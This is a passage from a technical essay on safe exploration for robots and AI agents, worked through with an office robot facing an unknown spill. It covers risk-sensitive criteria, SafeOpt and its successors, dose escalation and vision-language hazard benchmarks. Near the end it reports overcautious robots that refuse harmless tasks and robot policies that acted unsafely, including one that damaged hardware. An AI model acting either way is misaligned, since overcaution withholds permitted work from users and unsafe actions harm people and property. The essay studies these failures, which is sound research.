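So the agent should explore. Now suppose that it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting time up to then, and the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Even if one more try would settle the matter in every other case, its value is at most

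(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent has good reason to stop, although it may be wrong. If the action starts to pay at step 101, the agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues still think that stopping is reasonable, given what their theorem says about agents that try everything.

In this example, the agent loses only a little reward when a try fails. If it could lose 1,000, it would stop sooner or never start, provided it knew about the possible loss.

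### Whether correct reasoning needs a brake

Hubinger asked whether designers need to limit exploration, including an agent's exploration of what its goal should be. Shah answered that they need to only if the agent might miscalculate the value of information, because an agent with the right uncertainty should act optimally on it. Hubinger agreed, but replied that the right uncertainty could be quite hard to get, so his question was still open in practice.

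The spill example supports the logic of Shah's argument. The calculation already makes the robot refuse to mop immediately or to use a test that misses too often. If the designers also subtracted 8 points for any exploratory action, the robot would reject even the perfect test and leave every corridor with a harmless puddle closed.

But the calculation can be badly wrong if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the robot estimates that the test misses 1% of reactive spills when it really misses 20%. The robot calculates an average gain of 6.5 points per spill but actually loses an average of 12.4. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 7.5%, someone would have to test 39 independent samples known to be reactive and get no misses. That is feasible in a laboratory for chemicals the company can name in advance, but harder for spills of chemicals it didn't anticipate.

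A robot that overestimates the danger gives up at most 7.5 points per spill, while one that underestimates it can lose 1,001 points in a single afternoon. Hubinger's objection therefore seems stronger in practice where the harm is irreparable, because the robot cannot wait for experience to correct its beliefs.

### Risk-sensitive criteria

One response is to give more weight to bad outcomes instead of maximising the expected result. Researchers call such objectives risk-sensitive criteria, and three of them lead to quite different decisions about the spill.

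Under a worst-case criterion, the agent picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad. The worst result is −1,000 for mopping, −6 for a perfect test and 0 for cordoning off, so the robot always cordons off the area. It needs no probabilities for this choice but, like the controller that turned itself off, it never learns anything.

A milder version gives the agent a range of probabilities and has it maximise the lowest expected result within that range. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, so such an agent may pay to avoid free evidence. This finding depends on how the agent plans a sequence of decisions, and how it should do so is disputed.

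A variance criterion subtracts a penalty for how widely the results are spread. The variance is about 20 for a perfect test and about 92,000 for mopping immediately, so a moderate penalty rules out mopping immediately but still allows the test. However, the criterion penalizes unexpectedly good results as well as bad ones.

The third criterion looks only at the bad end. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), or tail loss, is the average result over the worst fraction α of cases. When α is 1 this is the ordinary expected result, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. With α at 0.5, the worst half of the cases for a perfect test consists of all the reactive spills (0.1) and some of the harmless ones (0.4), which gives

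(0.1 × −6 + 0.4 × 9) / 0.5 = 6.

So the robot still runs the test. If the test can miss, the figure becomes 6 − 199f, where f is the miss rate, and the largest acceptable miss rate falls from 7.5% to about 3%.

Tail loss also suits an agent that doesn't trust its own probabilities. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that it equals the expected result when an imaginary opponent changes the model's probabilities to make things as bad as possible. The opponent can make any whole sequence of events at most 1/α times as likely, so it cannot make the worst thing happen at every step. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to an agent that is unsure which MDP it is in. Within the same overall limit, the opponent can then make the bad MDPs more likely, bad luck within each one more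 likely, or both.

For the spill, setting α to 0.5 lets the opponent double the probability of a reactive liquid from 0.1 to 0.2. Repeating the ordinary calculation with 0.2 gives 6 − 199f, as before. The designers can therefore choose α based on how wrong the robot's probabilities might be.

This protection can also stop the robot from running useful tests. If α is below about 1/6, the robot must allow for a reactive spill being more than six times as likely as it estimates, and it will reject even a perfect test. If the robot estimates that its test misses 1% of the time but the true rate is 20%, an α small enough to cover that twentyfold error would stop it from testing at all. No value of α above zero protects against a danger missing from the robot's model, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

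## Inferring the effect of a large amount from a small one

A drop of the liquid can look harmless when a litre would be dangerous, and the calculations so far simply gave that possibility a probability. To get from a small test to a large amount, the robot needs an assumption about how harm changes with quantity. The usual one is a Lipschitz condition, a known limit on how fast an effect can change. If h(x) is the harm from handling x millilitres, the condition is that for any two amounts x and x′,

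|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|,

where L is the limit. Harm may rise slowly, level off or even fall, but it cannot rise by more than L for each extra millilitre.

Suppose the robot's sensors score harm from heat and fumes, the score must not go above 10, and L is 2 per millilitre. Handling no liquid does no harm, so 5 ml cannot score more than 10, and the robot can test that amount straight away. If the reading is 3, the score can rise by another 7. Even at the fastest possible rise, that would take 3.5 ml more, so the robot can go up to 8.5 ml. If harm really rises by 0.6 per millilitre, the next two readings allow it to go up to 10.95 ml and then to about 12.7 ml. The steps get shorter as the readings climb, and the robot never passes 16.7 ml, where the score would reach 10.

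By this reasoning, the robot learns very little from a single drop. A drop is about 0.05 ml, so a harmless one raises the amount the robot can safely handle from 5 ml to 5.05 ml. To establish that a litre is safe, it would need 199 tests with a reading of zero, each using 5 ml more than the last. If it took a fresh sample every time, it would use 99.5 litres of the liquid. It could instead add 5 ml at a time to the same bucket, but then it could not undo a harmful addition.

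The rule is safe only if L is high enough. If the true limit is 4, the first test of 5 ml could score 20. If a violent reaction begins abruptly at 6 ml, the robot sets it off with its next test, at 8.5 ml, even though it followed the rule. Smaller steps would not reveal the danger in advance, because the reading at 5.9 ml would be only about 3.5. They might reduce the damage, since a reaction in 6 ml might do less harm than one in 8.5 ml. The designers could choose a larger L to allow for sudden changes. But if harm can rise by 500 points within a tenth of a millilitre, L has to be 5,000, and the largest safe first test is 0.002 ml, a twenty-fifth of a drop.

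### SafeOpt

Real sensors are noisy, so the robot also has to allow for errors in its readings. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that does this. One of the paper's examples is a physician choosing among many therapies, some of them new. The physician can start with therapies similar to ones already known to be safe, and each good result makes a few more safe to try.

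SafeOpt estimates the unknown effect with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between the curve's values at any two points. In one common kernel, the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls with distance. A test therefore reduces uncertainty most at nearby amounts. If ℓ is 3 ml, an exact reading at 5 ml removes about 68% of the uncertainty (measured as a standard deviation) about the harm at 6 ml, about 20% at 8 ml, and less than 1% at 11 ml.

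The algorithm then works as follows, with the spill as the example.

1. The user supplies at least one option already known to be safe. For the robot, this could be handling no liquid at all.
2. SafeOpt fits the Gaussian process to the readings so far and calculates a confidence band for every option, μ ± √β × σ. Here μ is the estimate, σ is its standard deviation and β sets how wide the band is.
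3. It combines the pessimistic end of each band with the Lipschitz limit to find the safe set, the options that the evidence certifies as safe. If the band for harm at 5 ml runs from 2 to 4, SafeOpt assumes 4. That leaves 6 points, or 3 ml, so the safe set extends to 8 ml.
4. It looks for "expanders", safe options where another test might enlarge the safe set. If the harm at 5 ml turned out to be 2, the set would extend to 9 ml, so 5 ml is worth testing again. It also lists the safe options that might still turn out to be the best.
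5. It tests whichever of these has the widest band, adds the reading to its data and goes back to step 2.

Sui and colleagues proved that, if β is large enough, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that SafeOpt both tests only safe options throughout the run and finds, after a finite number of tests, an option almost as good as the best one it could safely reach. The user chooses δ. SafeOpt may miss a better option on the far side of a dangerous region. If harm rose above 10 at 12 ml and fell back below 10 by 20 ml, SafeOpt would stop short of 12 ml and never find out that 20 ml was safe.

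This version of SafeOpt maximises a single quantity, such as a patient's comfort, while keeping it above a safety threshold. The robot would need one of the later versions that measure safety separately, because if it only minimised harm, it would use no liquid.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on data from rats with spinal cord injuries. The rat data recorded muscle responses to 351 electrical stimulations. Some stimulation settings can cause pain and set back recovery. In both tests, SafeOpt explored much of what it could safely reach and rarely chose an option below the threshold, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule chose one fairly quickly. For one user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, the standard algorithm's fourth suggestion was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold.

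### When testing means going somewhere

SafeOpt can test any option in its safe set at any time. A robot in an MDP has to get to a state before it can test it, and it may not be able to leave. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore extended the method to MDPs in an algorithm called SafeMDP. Before the agent visits a new state, three conditions must hold:

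- The Gaussian process and the Lipschitz limit certify the state as safe.
- The agent can reach it in one step from the states it has already cleared.
- The agent can get back to those states without passing through an uncertified one.

SafeMDP again chooses the most uncertain state that might enlarge the safe set, and takes the shortest safe path to it. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores every state it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, and never enters an unsafe one. The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action will take it and is uncertain only about which states are safe.

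The researchers tested SafeMDP in a simulation of a Mars rover, using real terrain data for an area of 120 by 70 metres. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the safety limit at 25°. The area included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Within 525 rounds of testing, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach. When they removed the check for a way back, the rover soon got stuck. When they kept that check but removed the one on slopes, the rover treated the terrain as flat and tried to drive over the edge of the crater.

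However, the experiment did not use the β that the proof requires, because that value made the rover too cautious. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, aiming for safety in each round rather than over the whole run. If each of 525 rounds had an independent 1% chance of an unsafe step, the chance of at least one unsafe step during the run would be about 99.5%. The researchers also had to tune the Gaussian process's settings so that the rover was safe but could still explore, which is harder to do on unmapped ground.

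### Constants that users seldom know

Such shortcuts are common. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted SafeOpt to tune the controller of a flying robot, but dropped the Lipschitz limit and set the width of the confidence band to a fixed factor of 2. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of used a similar rule of thumb instead of the width the theory requires, so the safety proof no longer applies to any of them.

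The correct width depends on the RKHS norm, which measures how large and irregular the unknown function is relative to the chosen kernel. Users have to supply an upper limit on this norm before the first test. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of writing the norm and found none that would let an engineer work out such a limit from realistic knowledge of a machine or a patient.

To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a true norm of 10 and ran each method 10,000 times on each function. A run was unsafe if the algorithm tested at least one unsafe option.

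| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed factor of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| Lipschitz limit only | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

With the correct norm, SafeOpt was safe but so cautious that nearly a third of the runs made no progress. Setting the norm higher as a precaution made this much worse.

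The last row shows LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm. Its safety check leaves out the Gaussian process and uses only the Lipschitz limit L and a limit E on the sensor's error. In the spill example, if a reading can be wrong by up to 1 point, a reading of 3 at 5 ml might mean a harm of 4, so the robot can go up to only 8 ml instead of 8.5 ml. The Gaussian process still helps choose which safe amount to test next, but a bad estimate from it can only waste time. If L and E are correct, LoSBO is certain, not just highly likely, to avoid unsafe tests. However, it lacks SafeOpt's proof that the algorithm will find a nearly optimal option.

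An engineer can at least understand what L means. But in these experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown function. They point out that estimating L by experiment doesn't solve the problem, because those experiments would already have to be safe. They suggest getting L from knowledge of the physics or from an accurate simulation, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats this suggestion. This is reasonable for a motor that the engineers built themselves, but for the spill they would first need to know what the liquid is.

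Gaussian processes are also slow. The computation needed to update one grows with the cube of the number of readings, so ten times as many readings take about a thousand times as much computation. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps running totals for each state. A new reading changes only the totals for states within a distance λ, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of earlier readings. The algorithm needs a known L but no limit on the RKHS norm, and it keeps SafeMDP's conditions on reaching a state and getting back.

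The estimate that takes less computation is also less precise. Its error can be as large as L × λ plus a term for sensor noise, and more readings reduce only the noise term. If L is 2 and λ is 1 ml, the robot must allow for an error of at least 2 points. Even if thousands of readings at 5 ml average 3, it has to assume the harm there could be 5, and it can go no higher than 7.5 ml. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more steps.

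On Martian terrain, the new algorithm finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations, while an algorithm based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The new algorithm also reportedly certified 1,979 states as safe, against 674 for the other, but that comparison is doubtful because the grid described is 40 × 40, which gives only 1,600 cells, and about a sixth of those are unsafe. The new method makes safe exploration much faster for an agent that already knows L. The experiment does not show how a rover could find the right value, because L was set to 0.08 both here and on a randomly generated grid.

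### Pushing unknown objects

SafeMDP assumes that the agent always ends up where it meant to go. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* drops this assumption, which matters for the ground robot described earlier, because it can slip. Before the robot heads for a new state, every other state it might slip into must also be safe, and the robot must be able to get back from there even if it slips again on the way.

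This method was compared with an earlier algorithm that ignores slips, in 80 trials across eight simulated landscapes. The ground was so slippery that the robot moved as intended only 35% of the time. The new method reached the goal in every trial without a safety violation, while the older one reached it in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%. A version for continuous spaces dropped the guarantee of a way back to save computation. In 425 runs, it succeeded in about 70% and had violations in about 7%, while the older method succeeded in 42% and had violations in 50%.

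They then applied the method to a simulated robot arm that had to cross a table by pushing past unknown containers, which looked identical but weighed anything from 0.25 to 5 kg and balanced differently. Tipping any container by more than about 18° counted as unsafe. The arm moved a centimetre at a time, and the program learned how each container's tipping depended on the arm's position relative to it, so what it had learned still applied after the container moved. It treated the unpredictable effects of a push as random slips, and the researchers chose how much randomness to assume.

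| Method | Reached the goal | Tipped a container too far |
|---|---|---|
| Older algorithm, ignoring slips | 20 of 55 | 28 of 55 |
| *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, less randomness assumed | 45 of 55 | 2 of 55 |
| *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, more randomness assumed | 42 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

Zero violations in 55 trials is a good result, but compatible with a true violation rate of about 5%. The researchers also repeated the task with a real arm and Pringles cans weighted with rocks and foam. In both layouts they showed, the arm got across without tipping a can too far, while an arm that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over.

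This is the closest of these experiments to the office robot's problem, but containers are much easier to test than chemicals. A can leans before it falls, so the arm can move forward gradually and choose another route. The danger score also includes a penalty for being close to a container, which makes the score change more evenly. When the method runs out of places to explore, it becomes less cautious, narrowing its confidence band by 1% at a time down to a set minimum. That may be acceptable for a can of crisps, but a robot facing an unknown chemical should not take more risks just because it is stuck.

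### Dose escalation in drug trials

Doctors face a similar problem when they first give a new drug to people. They usually start well below the dose that did no harm in animals and raise it in stages, often by a smaller percentage each time. For example, a trial might use doses of 10, 20, 33, 50 and 70 mg.

Many cancer trials have used a rule called 3+3 to decide when to raise the dose. Doctors give three patients the same dose and watch them for a set period, often three or four weeks.

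- If none of the three has a serious side effect, the next three patients get the next dose.
- If one does, three more patients get the same dose. The trial goes up only if none of the new patients has a serious side effect.
- If two or more patients at a dose have serious side effects, the trial stops going up, and doctors usually recommend the dose below.

Suppose none of the first three patients has a serious side effect at 10 mg. At 20 mg, one of three patients has one, but none of the next three given the same dose does, so the trial goes up to 33 mg. Two of the three patients at that dose have serious side effects, and the doctors settle on 20 mg.

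Groups this small can easily mislead. If a dose causes serious side effects in a fraction p of patients, the chance that the trial goes up from it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

If 10% of patients would have a serious side effect, the trial moves to a higher dose about 91% of the time. At 30%, it does so 49% of the time, and at 50%, still 17% of the time.

Like the robot testing 5 ml and then 8.5 ml, the doctors use each result to decide whether to try a larger amount. But the 3+3 rule contains no L, so it doesn't limit how much worse the next dose can be. Patients therefore depend on the doctors' choice of doses and on prompt treatment. Doctors following the rule also find the limit only by harming people, since they stop raising the dose early only after at least two patients have had serious side effects. That can be justifiable for cancer patients who have consented and may benefit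 from the drug, if the side effects are treatable, but a robot would not be justified in injuring cleaners to find a safe amount of acid.

A small first dose can still cause serious harm if the evidence used to choose it doesn't apply to the people who receive it, as a 2006 trial in London showed. Six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that acts on the immune system, at one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. Human immune cells reacted to the antibody in a way that the monkeys' cells did not. The staff had also started the infusions only about ten minutes apart, so all six men had been given the drug before the first man's symptoms could serve as a warning.

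### Where scaling fails

For the office robot, a small test could give the wrong idea of a large spill in several ways.

- Some effects have a threshold. Petrol vapour, for example, burns only when it makes up more than about 1.4% of the air. A drop evaporating in a large room never comes close to that, but a litre in a cupboard can easily exceed it.
- Heat builds up in larger amounts. A reacting liquid produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. A litre has about 27 times less surface per millilitre than a drop of the same shape, so it gets hotter, and most reactions speed up as they get hotter. A thin puddle also cools better than a full tank, so the robot could start a runaway reaction just by mopping the liquid up.
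- Harm can be delayed. Dilute hydrofluoric acid may cause no pain for hours after it touches the skin, while it goes on damaging the tissue underneath. A robot that takes its reading after a minute would record a score of zero and move on to a larger amount.
- Harm can accumulate. Ten tests of 5 ml in a closed room may leave as much vapour in the air as one test of 50 ml. If the robot judges each test by its own size, it could stay within the limit every time and still fill the room with fumes.
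- The sample may not represent the rest. Oil floats on water, so a cloth touched to the surface might pick up only the oil. The edge of the puddle may have dried out or mixed with floor polish, and a large puddle may consist of two liquids that are only just starting to mix.

Designers could deal with some of these problems by also measuring temperature, time and the total vapour in the room, and setting a limit on how fast harm can change with each. But SafeOpt and LoSBO check every option on a grid, and Fiedler and colleagues note that such methods become impractical with more than about three variables. They offer a version of LoSBO that avoids the grid by searching only within a safe distance of each past test. Designers would still have to know how fast harm can change with each variable, and no version of the method protects against a variable they left out.

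## Gathering information without touching the hazard

Testing increasing amounts is safe only if the robot already knows something about the liquid, so it should first look for evidence it can get without contact. In the tiger example from Amodei and colleagues, this means starting with the book. The robot's possible sources of information about the puddle are listed here from least exposure to most.

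| Source | Exposure to the liquid | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a nearby bottle | None | The puddle may have come from something else, or someone may have refilled the bottle |
| Records of what the building stores | None | Lists go out of date, and visitors bring in their own products |
| Camera | The robot needs a clear view | Many harmless and dangerous liquids look alike |
| Gas sensor | The robot must enter any vapour | Each sensor detects only certain gases, and some dangerous liquids, such as caustic soda solution, give off hardly anything but water |
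| Drop test | Direct contact | A drop may not behave like the whole puddle |

Suppose a sensor reading loses the robot 0.5 points in time and misses 2% of reactive spills. With the spill's earlier figures, reading the sensor and acting on the result is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 6.5 points.

A drop test with the same miss rate is worth about 5.5 points. About half of the difference comes from the time the sensor saves, and the rest comes from the damage to the floor when a drop reacts. The sensor loses its advantage if it gives too many false alarms. If floor polish triggers it at one in five harmless spills, the robot closes those corridors unnecessarily and the plan is worth only 4.7 points.

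The robot could also use both tests, touching the liquid only after a clean sensor reading. If the two tests miss independently, this plan is worth about 7.5 points. It makes the drop test much safer, because the cloth touches a reactive liquid in one of every 500 spills instead of one in ten.

### Practising in a simulator

The robot could learn about some dangers before it meets a real puddle. Amodei and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn about danger in a simulator and then explore more conservatively in the real world. They expect some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary.

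The simulator may leave out the hazard that matters. Suppose its programmers gave each liquid a colour and a stickiness but no chemistry. The robot could mop a million simulated puddles, some labelled as acid, without producing a harmful gas. Its perfect record would show only that the simulator cannot produce the gas. More practice in the simulator would not correct this omission, and might make the robot more confident about mopping real acid.

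### Learning from demonstrations

An agent can also learn by watching experts do the task. Amodei and colleagues note that such demonstrations might remove the need for exploration altogether. If they don't, the agent could use them to learn a baseline policy and then explore only small departures from it.

But experts' demonstrations seldom include accidents. Suppose the robot watches recordings of an experienced cleaner mopping up 1,000 spills without harm. The cleaner recognised other spills as dangerous and left them to the safety staff, so they aren't in the recordings. If the robot takes the 1,000 spills as typical, it will conclude that mopping is always safe. To copy the cleaner's caution, it would also need to see the spills the cleaner refused to mop and the signs that they were dangerous.

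### Asking people to judge imagined behaviour

A third method, ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), lets an agent learn about accidents that nobody has demonstrated. The agent imagines things it might do, and a person says which of them would be bad. The post by Leike and Reddy mentioned at the start describes the method, and *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) gives the full account.

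1. The agent collects data about how its surroundings respond to actions. Reddy and colleagues mostly used random actions for this. The agent then trains a model that predicts what happens next and estimates how realistic an imagined sequence of events is.
2. The agent composes an imagined sequence τ that makes J(τ) + λ log p(τ) as large as possible. Here J(τ) measures how useful it would be to have a person judge the sequence, p(τ) is its probability according to the model, and λ sets how much realism counts.
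3. A person labels each step of the sequence as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The agent trains a group of neural networks to predict these labels, then returns to step 2. The person can stop when the imagined sequences show that the agent has understood.
5. In the real environment, the agent plans ahead with its model and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

The agent uses four versions of J. One selects behaviour on which the neural networks disagree, and another selects behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled. A third selects for the highest predicted reward, which exposes cases where the agent wrongly rates behaviour as good. The fourth selects for the lowest predicted reward, so that the person sees plenty of unsafe behaviour.

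The predicted labels determine the reward. In one experiment, a good step was worth 1 point, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the networks give a step an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the agent would choose a neutral step instead.

That experiment was a navigation task on a flat square containing a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the corner away from the trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner and had to get around the trap to reach the goal. Demonstrations alone would not have taught the agent about the trap. They also led it to predict that continuing past the goal was good, until the labels corrected this. Two comparison methods, which collected labels on real behaviour in the training environment, rarely went near the trap and learned nothing about it. Their agents failed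 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered one.

Reddy and colleagues also tested ReQueST on a car racing game and on recognising handwritten digits, where the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4. ReQueST beat the comparison methods on both. In the racing game, removing the search for low-reward behaviour hurt performance most, because the agent then saw too few examples of driving off the road. When the researchers tested navigation and digit recognition under the training conditions, ReQueST did about as well as the other methods or worse.

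The navigation result depended on a lot of help from the researchers. They programmed in the rules of movement and let the agent ask about any point on the map, so it could ask about the trap without knowing how to get there. In all three tasks, programs that knew the correct labels simulated the person. The random actions used to train a model can themselves be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues argued that an agent could reuse one model for many tasks, which would mean fewer accidents per task, or could train it on safe demonstrations instead.

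Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the second option with real people. Their agent had to collect three apples in a simulated three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and the agent learned a model from the recordings. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching short videos generated by the model and drawing a curve to show how good or bad each moment was.

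A standard learning agent eventually collected all three apples, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent collected two on average, with between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them contractors' mistakes. When the researchers repeated the process without the recordings that contained falls, the agent was about as safe as before, so it had learned to avoid falling without an example of a fall in its data.

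It could do this because the cliff edge was visible from a distance, and the contractors gave low scores for going near it. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the situation goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest that practice with plastic cups might help in some cases. The unknown spill seems more like the cup than the cliff, because a mop approaching acid looks like a mop approaching water until it touches the liquid.

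The office robot's imagined video might also be wrong. If the robot's model doesn't include a reaction that gives off toxic gas, the video will show a clean floor and the person will label it good. Even an accurate video of mopping acid would teach the robot only that mopping acid is bad, not whether the puddle in front of it is acid.

### What language and vision models know about hazards

Many newer robots plan with a vision-language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and images. That training data probably covers more chemical accidents than any cleaner has read about, so the model starts with knowledge that the earlier agents had to learn. To use that knowledge safely, it has to recognise a hazard in a real scene, signal when it is uncertain, and choose a safe next step.

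*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 164 laboratory tasks. A robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists photographed a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The tasks fell into four levels of danger. A model could go ahead with harmless tasks, but had to check its work on low-risk ones, stop and alert someone on moderate-risk ones, and refuse the most dangerous.

The test had two parts. The first had 1,439 multiple-choice questions. In the second, the model had to list the unsafe features of a scene, explain the danger and write a plan. Sun and colleagues combined the results of the second part into a safety score out of 100. The overlap in the table is the number of unsafe features that both the model and the experts listed, as a percentage of all those that either listed.

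| | Multiple-choice accuracy | Safety score | Overlap with experts' list | Moderate and high risks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3 | 87.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 36.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 38.2% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 33.0% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 24.3% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score of any model in the main comparison, but it still underestimated about a third of the more serious risks. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet did equally well on the multiple-choice questions, but their safety scores differed by almost ten points. This gap is a reason to be cautious about tests that involve no robot, such as LabSafety Bench, a 2024 set of 3,128 laboratory safety items. A model may choose the right answer from a list and still overlook the same danger on a cluttered bench. Newer models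 are already in use and may do better.

In LABSHIELD, the models' visual attention went mostly to opaque, high-contrast objects and they neglected transparent glassware, so they might also miss the spill if the liquid is clear. Sharper images helped, and the wrist cameras gave more useful detail about hazards than the more distant views. The robot may therefore have to choose between seeing the liquid well and keeping away from it.

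*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version of ASIMOV, Google DeepMind's series of robot safety tests. Its written scenarios and generated videos are based on hospital injury reports. In one scenario, a three-year-old has put a grandmother's pill in their mouth. The model must identify the likely injury, judge how serious it is and say whether a proposed action would help.

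The three largest models tested, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the type of injury from text with 92.3% accuracy on average. Judging actions was harder, and the best models were right 74% of the time about whether an action was safe and 66% of the time about how much danger remained afterwards. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower for videos than for text. Smaller models generally did worse, which matters because robots often need a small model that can respond quickly.

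Another part of the test gave models a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. They pointed to an unsuitable object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More time to reason and extra training on examples of reasoning about such limits each improved their results.

### Admitting uncertainty and choosing a safe step

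The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to the problem of the unknown spill. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model controlling a robot can refuse tasks that break its operating limits, stop the robot in an emergency, hold off on unfamiliar tasks when confidence is low, and ask a person for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced it in July along with a new planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2.

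*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. It also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. These abilities are important, but a model could pass both tests and still be overconfident about a clear liquid, because the contents of a puddle aren't visible in the way an approaching person is.

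Knowing what is dangerous does not guarantee safe behaviour either. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeVLA-Bench, a benchmark that checks simulated robots' movements against formal safety rules. Policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks still did something unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. For instance, a robot can put a pot on the right burner but hit something else on the way. In another evaluation, researchers stopped testing a leading model on a real robot after its actions damaged the hardware.

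A test of safe behaviour must also catch robots that are too cautious, since one that refuses every task would cause no accidents but do no useful work. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) therefore includes safe household scenes alongside hazardous ones. It tests twelve vision-language models, which can choose to refuse, and five models that turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. The second group cannot explicitly refuse, so doing nothing counts as a refusal. Some models had extra training on the movements and objects in the test scenes, but that training included no hazards.

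### Knowing chemistry and identifying the liquid

A model may have learned that bleach and ammonia produce toxic gas when mixed, but still be unable to tell from a photograph whether the puddle contains either. More knowledge of chemistry can't supply information the photograph lacks. Suppose 95% of harmless spills look clear, but so do 60% of reactive ones. Seeing a clear puddle then lowers the chance that it is reactive only from 10% to about 6.6%. With this spill's figures, mopping is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 1%. A clean reading from the gas sensor described earlier would lower it from 10% to about 0.2%.

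The model's knowledge of chemistry can still help the robot decide which evidence to look for. It might include the fact that indicator paper can detect caustic soda but a gas sensor cannot. The robot might also use it to avoid the damp cloth, because water can make concentrated sulphuric acid boil and spatter. The model can also suggest dangers that the designers left out of the robot's calculations. A safe planner would keep those possibilities open until an observation ruled them out, and would not identify the liquid just because it could describe one that looked the same.

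## Keeping a test reversible and contained

If labels, cameras and gas sensors don't identify the puddle, the robot may still have to touch it, but it can arrange the test so that a bad result does little lasting harm. It can make sure that it will be able to undo the effect, for instance by neutralising any acid it spreads, or to return to a safe state itself, such as standing at its charger. It can also confine the harm to a small space with nobody in it. A test may have one of these protections without the others.

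Suppose the robot draws up a drop with a dry plastic pipette, puts it in a jar with some detergent and closes the lid. If the drop reacts, the reaction is irreversible, but the fumes stay in the jar. The jar also prevents the 5-point loss from marking the floor in the earlier calculation, which raises the value of a perfect test from 7.5 points to 8. Keeping water and detergent away from the puddle matters more. If a damp cloth sets off one reactive puddle in ten and a dry pipette only one in a hundred, the cloth test loses about 2.5 points on average, while the jar test gains 7.

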